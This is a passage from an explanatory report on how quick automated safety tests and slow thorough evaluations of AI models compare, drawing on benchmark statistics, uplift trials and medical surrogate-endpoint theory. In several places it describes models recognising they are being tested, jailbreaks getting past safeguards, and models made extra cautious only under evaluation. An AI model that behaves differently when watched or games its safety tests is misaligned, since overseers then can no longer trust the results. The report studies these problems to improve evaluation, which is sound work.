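# Quick and thorough safety evaluations of AI models, and how release schedules decide between them

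## What quick and thorough safety evaluations are

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm or help someone else cause it. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

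Some safety evaluations take an afternoon, and others take most of a year. A program can put several hundred questions to a model and grade the answers within a working day. A trial that compares volunteers working with and without the model needs recruitment, ethics approval and weeks of sessions. In this report, a quick evaluation is a cheap, mostly automated test that takes minutes to days and stands in for a slower one. A thorough evaluation is slow and expensive. It may be a human trial, a long outside investigation, or red teaming, in which experts deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a model fail.

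A quick evaluation is a proxy, a measure that people use in place of what they want to know because it is easier to obtain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how a proxy can diverge from its target, especially once developers select or train models for a good score.

Quick and thorough evaluations usually differ in more than time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) sorts capability tests partly by the number of tasks and by how evaluators assess the outcome. A typical quick evaluation has many short tasks and produces one average score. In a thorough one, people may read the whole record of a single task that ran for days.

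### What evaluators want to know

Evaluators may test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that can plan a cyberattack may refuse every direct request to do so but comply when the request is framed as fiction.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when evaluators make a serious effort to draw out its abilities, which they call elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the large developers' industry body, says the aim is to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability before anyone adds safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists the usual elicitation methods: better prompts, extra training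 on similar tasks, ways around the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. A model that fails a hacking exercise on a bare prompt may pass it with tools and ten attempts. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise points out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the harm the model could do.

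Developers tie capability tests to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two such thresholds. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and their results.) A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Evaluators cannot safely test such abilities in full, so they look for a safer measure that tracks them. They may also choose in advance a score on a quick evaluation, called an indicative threshold, that signals the model may have reached the capability threshold.

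Tests of behaviour, or propensity, examine what a model does when nobody is pushing it to its limits. Anthropic's guide uses the term "safety eval" only for these tests and sums them up as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input may be an openly harmful request or an innocent one that touches on something dangerous, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The Frontier Model Forum also counts tests of capability as safety evaluations, and this report follows that wider usage.

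Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular difficulty for behaviour tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness that the model states in its output or reasoning from awareness that only inspecting its internal workings would reveal. Awareness matters for the test if it changes how the model acts, because the model's good conduct is then evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

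Safeguard tests check the protections that keep users from accessing a model's harmful abilities. These include the model's training to refuse and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards. The same model can have different safeguards in different versions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. One capability test can cover both versions, but evaluators have to test each set of safeguards separately.

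### Methods, time and cost

The fastest method is a fixed question set, or benchmark. The AI Security Institute describes asking a model hundreds of questions for "a quick read on its capabilities". A program can easily score multiple-choice answers. For open questions, a second AI model grades the answers against criteria that experts wrote, and the institute checks that model's grades against human ones. A run can take minutes or hours of computing. A batch of automated tests takes the institute a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report.

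A current example is the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques. Gray Swan, the security company that publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs its benchmarks on each new release and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Because every model gets the same questions, the results are easy to compare. The drawback is that such question sets can be "broad but shallow", according to the British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute.

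Automated attack and audit programs take hours to days and don't rely on fixed questions. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An AI "auditor" makes a plan and holds a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the model calls. If one approach turns up nothing, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model then scores the transcripts so that people can find and read the most worrying ones. The first demonstration used 111 of these descriptions, and Anthropic says that testing one hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on work.

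A companion tool, Bloom, tests a single behaviour in more depth. It turns a description of the behaviour into many scenarios, runs them and estimates how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic needed only a few days to design and generate test suites for four behaviours, with 100 conversations in each. Because the scenarios change from run to run, a Bloom score means little without the configuration file that produced it. Anthropic has since merged the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit.

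Expert red teaming takes weeks and has specialists in fields such as virology or computer crime work with the model directly. They may probe the defined steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its most intensive work of this kind. Experts can follow up a surprising answer, which is impossible with a question set, but they cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once. Some searches for jailbreaks run longer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe bug bounties that offered outsiders payment for jailbreaks of the company's biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026.

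Human trials take months. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a working laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the day. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Apart from two coordinators, the staff did not know who was in which group. Researchers call this an uplift study because it measures how much the model adds to what people can do without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

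Quick and thorough evaluations differ less clearly in cost than in time. In an essay on the lessons of this trial, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it for more than a year. Building a good biology benchmark costs a similar amount; the essay gives about $0.4 million for one well-known example and $2.9 million for another. Reusing a benchmark is cheap, since testing another model takes only another run, but most benchmarks now become too easy for new models within months. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so adding a second model to a trial already under way is fairly easy, while starting a new trial for every release is expensive.

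One approach is tiered evaluation, in which every model gets quick tests and only some go on to thorough ones. OpenAI's safety policy, for instance, separates automated evaluations from slower "deep dives".

### Where tests fall in a release

During training, a developer can run automated tests on saved versions of the model, known as checkpoints. The AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks. A worrying result at this stage can still change almost anything, including the rest of the training, the security around the model's files and when work on safeguards begins. Starting that work early helps because METR's essay estimates that recent classifiers against weapons misuse took teams of engineers months to build. However, a checkpoint may differ from the version released to the public.

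Towards the end of training, the developer has a candidate for release. The Frontier Model Forum places capability tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before it gets its safeguards, when it is usually at its most capable. Safeguard tests follow. Results can still lead to stronger safeguards, more training or a later release date, but little time remains. According to METR's essay, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and the press has reported developers cutting their testing short. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model and limited information, as well as little time.

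A developer's own staff and systems often start using a model before the public does. This internal deployment carries risks too, for example if the model misuses its access to company systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, monitoring of use inside the company, and unreleased models. Test results during internal deployment can change the model's permissions and how closely people watch it, but they cannot undo what the model has already done.

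At public release, the developer decides who gets the model and with which safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, all users get Fable, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An outside test may have to happen weeks before release. On the day of the release, METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, but they dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concerned an early snapshot of the model.

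Testing can continue after release, and some tests have to be repeated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests after a developer trains the model further, changes its safeguards or gives it a new tool. The AI Security Institute also recommends repeating them after developments outside the company, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can respond to a bad result by tightening safeguards for every user, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

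### Three meanings of "predict"

When people say that a quick evaluation predicts something, they may mean any of three things. The sections below treat these separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for another. To illustrate the difference, suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 harmful requests and a model complies with 20 of them, or 2%.

A quick evaluation may predict the score on the full version of the same test. Here the developer would send 100 of the requests and hope for a result near 2%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shortcut across eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, using statistics that estimate how informative each question is. Even if the two scores matched exactly, the full benchmark might not measure anything that matters.

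A quick evaluation may also predict the result of a different, more thorough test, such as whether experts given three weeks will find a reliable jailbreak. A missed failure is a model that passes the quick evaluation but fails the thorough one, or would fail it if anyone ran it. A false alarm is a model that fails the quick evaluation but passes the thorough one. According to the AI Security Institute, how far quick results can serve as proxies for slower tests is a key open question. A useful check, from *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), is to ask what an evaluation measured and then which claims that supports. For example, a 2% score on these 1,000 requests supports a claim about these requests, sent in this form.

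Finally, a quick evaluation may predict the rate of failure in real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request like those in the benchmark. Ten million conversations would then contain 1,000 such requests. If the model gives harmful answers to 2% of them, as it did on the benchmark, that makes 20 harmful answers, or two per million conversations. Estimating the one in 10,000 requires data on real use, which the benchmark doesn't provide. Real use also differs from a benchmark in how people behave. For example, if each of those 1,000 people tries five times, with an independent 2% chance of a harmful answer each time, about 96 of them will get at least one.

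## How to tell whether a cheap test predicts a thorough one

To find out whether a quick evaluation can stand in for a thorough one, researchers often run both on a set of existing models and compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It does not measure how likely a particular model is to fail the thorough test after passing the quick one, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing that model.

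### Why a high correlation can mislead

Suppose 30 models take both tests, and rank 1 means safest. The rankings agree except that the model in first place on the quick test comes last on the thorough one, so each of the other 29 moves up one place. Spearman's formula squares the difference between each model's two ranks and adds up the squares. The misjudged model contributes 29² = 841 and the others contribute 1 each, which makes 870. The correlation is then

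1 − (6 × 870) / (30 × (30² − 1)) = 1 − 5,220 / 26,970 ≈ 0.81.

That figure is high. For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams. But a developer who released the model with the best quick score would have released the most dangerous of the 30.

A low correlation can mislead too. Suppose three of the 30 models fail the thorough test, and the quick test puts those three at the bottom in the right order but ranks the other 27 at random. The correlation would average only about 0.27, but with its pass mark just above the bottom three, the quick test would get every release decision right. The correlation is low because it reflects every change in rank, including those that don't cross the pass mark and so don't affect release.

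### Missed failures and false alarms

It is more useful to set a pass mark on each test and count the errors. Sensitivity is the share of models failing the thorough test that the quick test also fails. Specificity is the share of models passing the thorough test that the quick test also passes. Low sensitivity means many missed failures, and low specificity means many false alarms. Here is an invented example with 200 models:

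| | Fails thorough test | Passes thorough test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails quick test | 16 | 18 (false alarms) | 34 |
| Passes quick test | 4 (missed failures) | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and the specificity is 162/180, or 90%. Of the 166 models that pass the quick test, 4 (2.4%) would fail the thorough one. Now suppose that in a more capable generation, half of the 200 models would fail the thorough test. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the quick test misses 20 of the 100 bad models and passes 90 of the 100 good ones. A model that passes the quick test now has an 18% chance of failing the thorough one (20 of 110), because more of the models are bad.

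A stricter pass mark on the quick test catches more bad models but also sends more good ones to an unnecessary thorough test. The quick test's sensitivity means little without its specificity, because a test that failed every model would have perfect sensitivity.

Some published scores hide this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines sensitivity with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

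Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because it can only be measured on models that have failed the thorough test, and there may be few of them. Suppose a quick test has caught all ten known failures. A test with a true sensitivity of only 74% would still catch all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this result does not rule out that the quick test misses about a quarter of the models that would fail the thorough one.

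### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. They use surrogate endpoints, which are measures that replace the outcome patients care about, usually because that outcome takes too long to observe or because collecting it would be unethical (*Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, 2026). For example, the peak level of a cardiac enzyme in the blood can stand in for the damage a heart attack has done to the muscle (*Predictions as Surrogates*, 2025).

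The statistician Ross Prentice set out the first formal criteria in 1989. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The most demanding criterion, as *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) states it, is that the outcome must be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. Among patients with the same enzyme level, those who took the drug should fare no better or worse than those who did not. If their outcomes differ, the drug affects the outcome in a way that the surrogate doesn't capture.

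The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, is the standard warning about relying on a substitute measure. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The trial randomly assigned 1,498 survivors whose extra beats had responded to the drugs to keep taking them or to take a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats but also harmed patients in a way that counting those beats could not detect.

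Correlation among patients was therefore the wrong evidence, because it shows only that patients with a better surrogate value tend to do better. A regulator needs correlation among trials, which shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Marc Buyse and colleagues developed a method for estimating this by pooling many trials. Surrogates still mislead. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs that win accelerated approval in the United States on a surrogate never reach full approval after trials that measure clinical outcomes, and that a model can be excellent at predicting an outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it.

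Safety training could fail in the same way as the heart drugs. Models that refuse more of a benchmark's harmful requests may generally be harder to jailbreak. But training that teaches a model to recognise the benchmark's phrasing would raise its refusal score without making it harder to jailbreak.

### Applying the theory to AI systems

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, uses this theory to work out when a company can release a change to an AI product after automated tests alone, without an A/B test. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The paper treats each product change as the equivalent of a drug trial. The company needs to know whether changes that raise the automated score also improve outcomes for users. Showing that an AI grader agrees with human graders does not establish this, and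 neither does showing that a benchmark ranks different models as people would.

Schultzberg proves that the two kinds of evidence from medicine are logically independent. Prentice's condition can hold exactly within every trial even when the effect on the surrogate gives no information about the effect on the outcome across trials. This could happen, for instance, if the surrogate and the outcome rose together after some changes and moved in opposite directions after others. The surrogate can also predict the outcome perfectly across trials when Prentice's condition fails in all of them.

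The paper then derives a rule for sorting changes into three groups: release, reject, or run the slow test. In its invented example, a company changes a customer support agent, and the squared correlation between true effects on the automated score and true effects on customers is 0.6, which means a correlation of about 0.77. On the paper's assumptions, a change that raises the measured score by x points has an expected real effect of

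0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) points,

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the score rises by 1 point, the expected benefit is about 0.10 points, and there is still a 33% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse. To bring that risk down to 10%, the score has to rise by 2.94 points. Only 14% of changes clear that bar, and another 6% are bad enough to reject outright. The other 80% still need an A/B test, despite a correlation that many researchers would call strong.

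A developer could apply the same rule to safety by replacing the A/B test with the thorough evaluation, but estimating the rule reliably takes many past cases. In Schultzberg's simulations, a company that estimated the rule from 100 past changes had an error rate above its 5% target in 20% of runs. With 400 past changes, the share of runs above the target fell to 6%. An AI developer is unlikely to have close to 100 releases that each had a human trial, so this kind of fitting isn't yet feasible for the most expensive tests.

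The observed correlation can also be much too low or much too high. Random error in both tests lowers it. In the example, the true squared correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Mixing different kinds of change can raise it. Schultzberg constructs two groups with no relationship within either group, yet the pooled data have a squared correlation of 0.81. This is a danger with AI models because old and new generations often differ on both tests. A quick test might separate the generations well but be useless for choosing between two release candidates from the same generation.

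AI graders can introduce errors that adding more questions does not fix. Schultzberg gives the example of a change that raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The grader marks 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it scores the new style more harshly. The measured share therefore falls by 0.25 points, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that incorrect figure.

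In the paper's one test on real data, the surrogate was weak. Schultzberg took 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had tried different headlines on its readers, and had an AI model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, but after correction for noise the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. The rule sent every headline to a live test. The weak relationship is not surprising, since clear headlines don't always attract clicks, but many safety proxies have a similar mismatch with their targets.

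*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating models in stages, like the phases of a clinical trial. It separates assumptions about the task from assumptions about the outcome. A benchmark can be made more like the real task, but only data on outcomes can show whether doing well at the task helps patients.

### How well safety tests agree with one another

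Most of the evidence compares quick tests with other quick tests. These comparisons can't show that either test predicts a thorough one, but they show how much a score depends on the choice of test.

Ren and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in 2024. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks into one general capability score, then checked how each safety benchmark correlated with it. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday ethical judgment and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present a model as safer when it is only more capable, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), and more capable models were more sycophantic,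 meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The models in the study are now several generations old.

Later studies support the general finding but also qualify it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety property often didn't. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between pairs of benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" covers several different things.

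The same study found that whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader predicted their agreement better than whether they had the same label. If a developer checks a quick test against a thorough one with the same kind of AI grader, any agreement between the tests may therefore reflect the grader's tendencies. Human grading or a measured outcome is a more demanding check.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions, agree poorly on which models are safest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, about what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with 18 somewhat older models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small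 model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it got 4% of them right. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can create a misleading pattern. Across seven models, AgentHarm and this measure from R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless ones. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many comparisons of safety tests use seven or fewer models.

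Tests that target similar behaviour can agree better. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence for that behaviour only, and the uncertainty is large (0.17 to 0.97). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study with the opposite result, in which Zaman and colleagues tested how much six models manipulated in six environments. The rankings in different environments had an average correlation of just 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment was almost useless for predicting its rank in another.

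None of these comparisons uses recorded incidents as the outcome. This is a large gap, because benchmarks rarely measure harm itself. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% cover only risks defined in advance and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

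The comparison of quick tests with slow ones is clearer for capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and it also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the index had GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which compared six models on 11 work tasks, found that these two had the same average score, 65%, so the lead on the index did not mean better work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The October mismatch involves a single pair of models, and all these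 results concern ability at office work, not safety.

### When a fitted relationship breaks

A developer with enough data can fit a relationship between a quick test and a thorough one, but applying it to the next model assumes that this model resembles the earlier ones in the relevant way. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. A new training method can make that assumption false. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking safety benchmarks whenever developers adopt new training techniques, and later results suggest why. In their 2024 data, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. On a different jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between capability and resistance among 21 models from 2024–25 (+0.08) and a positive one in a larger set of 41 (+0.34). Part of the difference may come from the tests or from chance, but a developer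 who relied on the 2024 relationship would have expected a negative relationship in both sets.

Training against the proxy is a more direct threat. Ulurmak and Kurban connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a developer trains a model on requests like those in the quick test, the score can improve without any change in what the thorough test would find. Choosing among finished models can also make the score misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that all comply with 2% of harmful requests, and tests each on its own random sample of 500. Each checkpoint will give ten harmful answers on average, but the best of the 20 will typically give about five by luck. The developer picks that one and reports a rate of 1%, half the true figure. Retesting it on fresh requests would correct this error, but would not undo training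 that had taught the model to pass that kind of test.

Saturation makes a test uninformative more gradually. When nearly every model gets close to the best possible score, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak technique, 11 refused every request and so received the same score, although they were not equally safe. When the researchers averaged over three techniques instead, no model had a perfect score, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

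A developer may not notice any of these changes once the quick test decides which models get the thorough one. Models that pass the quick test no longer get the thorough one, so the data don't show which failures the quick test missed. Schultzberg's remedy is to send a random share of the passing cases to the thorough test anyway.

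## Fewer questions and fewer trials

A developer can make a safety test quicker by asking fewer questions or by running each question fewer times. How much information this loses depends on what the developer wants to learn. A few dozen well-chosen questions can often reproduce a model's score on a benchmark of thousands, and about 300 answers without a failure make a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely. Tests this small are not much help in finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. For failures that rare, researchers have begun to extrapolate from small samples.

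### How to shorten a benchmark

Some questions are more useful than others for comparing models. If every model tested so far has refused a request, sending it to one more will probably not help compare them. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing, uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate how informative each question is. In a safety benchmark, the test-takers are models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

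The usual version is the two-parameter model, which gives the probability of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's level of whatever the benchmark measures, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The question's difficulty, b, is the level of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around b. If a question has a = 2 and b = 1, a model with θ = 0 responds safely 12% of the time and a model with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. If a were 0.5, the figures would be 38% and 62%, and the question would separate the two models poorly.

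Researchers estimate a and b from existing models' answers. An adaptive test can then choose questions for a new model one at a time. It starts from a rough estimate of θ, calculates the information a²P(1 − P) for every unused question, and asks the one with the highest value. After each response, it updates the estimate and repeats. Since P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, the test favours questions whose outcome is hard to predict. For the question above, the information is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 if the model has θ = 1, but only 0.07 if it has θ = 3 and would almost certainly respond safely.

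Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five questions that each provide 1 unit of information would give a standard error of 0.2. However, the forum post *Enough is enough* points out that the sum is correct only if the questions are independent once θ is known. Twenty rewordings of one request provide much less information than the sum.

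### How well short forms reproduce the full score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total, collecting one answer per question from up to 192 models. They fitted the statistics on a random three-quarters of the models, predicted the full scores of the remaining quarter, and repeated this for 20 splits. They found that the eight benchmarks measured about three separate traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, so they built one fixed test of 25 questions for each trait.

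The gain over 25 random questions was modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean squared) fell from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness, from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness, and from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm. Adaptive tests did better on some individual benchmarks. About ten questions were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18–34% lower than with ten random questions, and the tests used 97–99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. With 50 questions, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

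Even 192 models is a small sample by the standards of human testing, so some questions look informative by luck. The researchers split the models in half and used one half to pick AdvBench's 25 most discriminating questions. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Statistical corrections that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values raised that share to 68%.

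*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports a similar study on six benchmarks. The study measured how well short tests ranked ten models left out of the fitting, averaging over 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the number of questions an adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation reached with the same number of randomly chosen questions. The last column shows how much the questions differ in discrimination (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

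| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions needed by adaptive test | Correlation with as many random questions | Spread of discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
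| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Careful selection should help most when a few questions discriminate far better than the rest, because a random sample will usually miss them. AIR-Bench fits this account well, since six chosen questions out of 5,694 were enough, although random selection caught up at around 50. But the spread of discrimination is only a rough guide to when selection helps. Selection also helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where the questions are fairly uniform. On SafetyBench it helped in very short tests, but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000.

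The same statistics can show when a model's answers form an unlikely pattern, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, the check flagged 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the extra caution. It flagged 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model with its earlier results caught most of these runs. A model that had learned to evade such checks might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

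### What a short form can miss

The short forms in both studies predict only the full benchmark's score or ranking, not a red team's verdict or the model's safety after release. They can also miss failures that the full benchmark would have found. Suppose 5 of 5,000 questions expose a serious flaw in a new model. A random sample of 25 questions has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of those five. To raise that chance to 95%, the sample would need about 2,250 questions, almost half the benchmark. Yet missing all five changes the score by only 0.1 percentage points, so the short form would still look highly accurate.

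Choosing questions by how much information they provide does not solve this and may make it worse. If every earlier model passed those five questions, the data contain no evidence that the questions can distinguish between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions with no variation in results before fitting, which is reasonable for ranking the models they had. But a new model is then not tested on those questions, even if it would be the first to fail one.

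Short forms also make similar models harder to tell apart, which is a problem for a developer choosing between two checkpoints. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) studied this on capability benchmarks, counting a comparison as reliable if the short form picked the better model at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method of choosing them was reliable for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with 12,032 questions. Telling similar models apart often took 250 questions, and at that length random selection worked about as well as the specialised methods. When models of the same size were compared on 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons were unreliable.

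The method is also weaker on new models, which are the ones a developer needs to test. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those in the fitting data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which selects whole benchmarks instead of questions, found that newer models in one widely used collection of results were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones with every selection method tested. Both safety studies tested their short forms on randomly chosen models, so their error figures are probably too low for the next generation of models.

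Short versions of a test are therefore better suited to frequent checks during training than to the final decision on release. When that decision is made, the developer has only one candidate to test, and running all 5,000 questions on it takes only hours. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also suggest using short versions for frequent checks during training.

### What a clean result rules out

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers in a test. To see what this rules out, suppose the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

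(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

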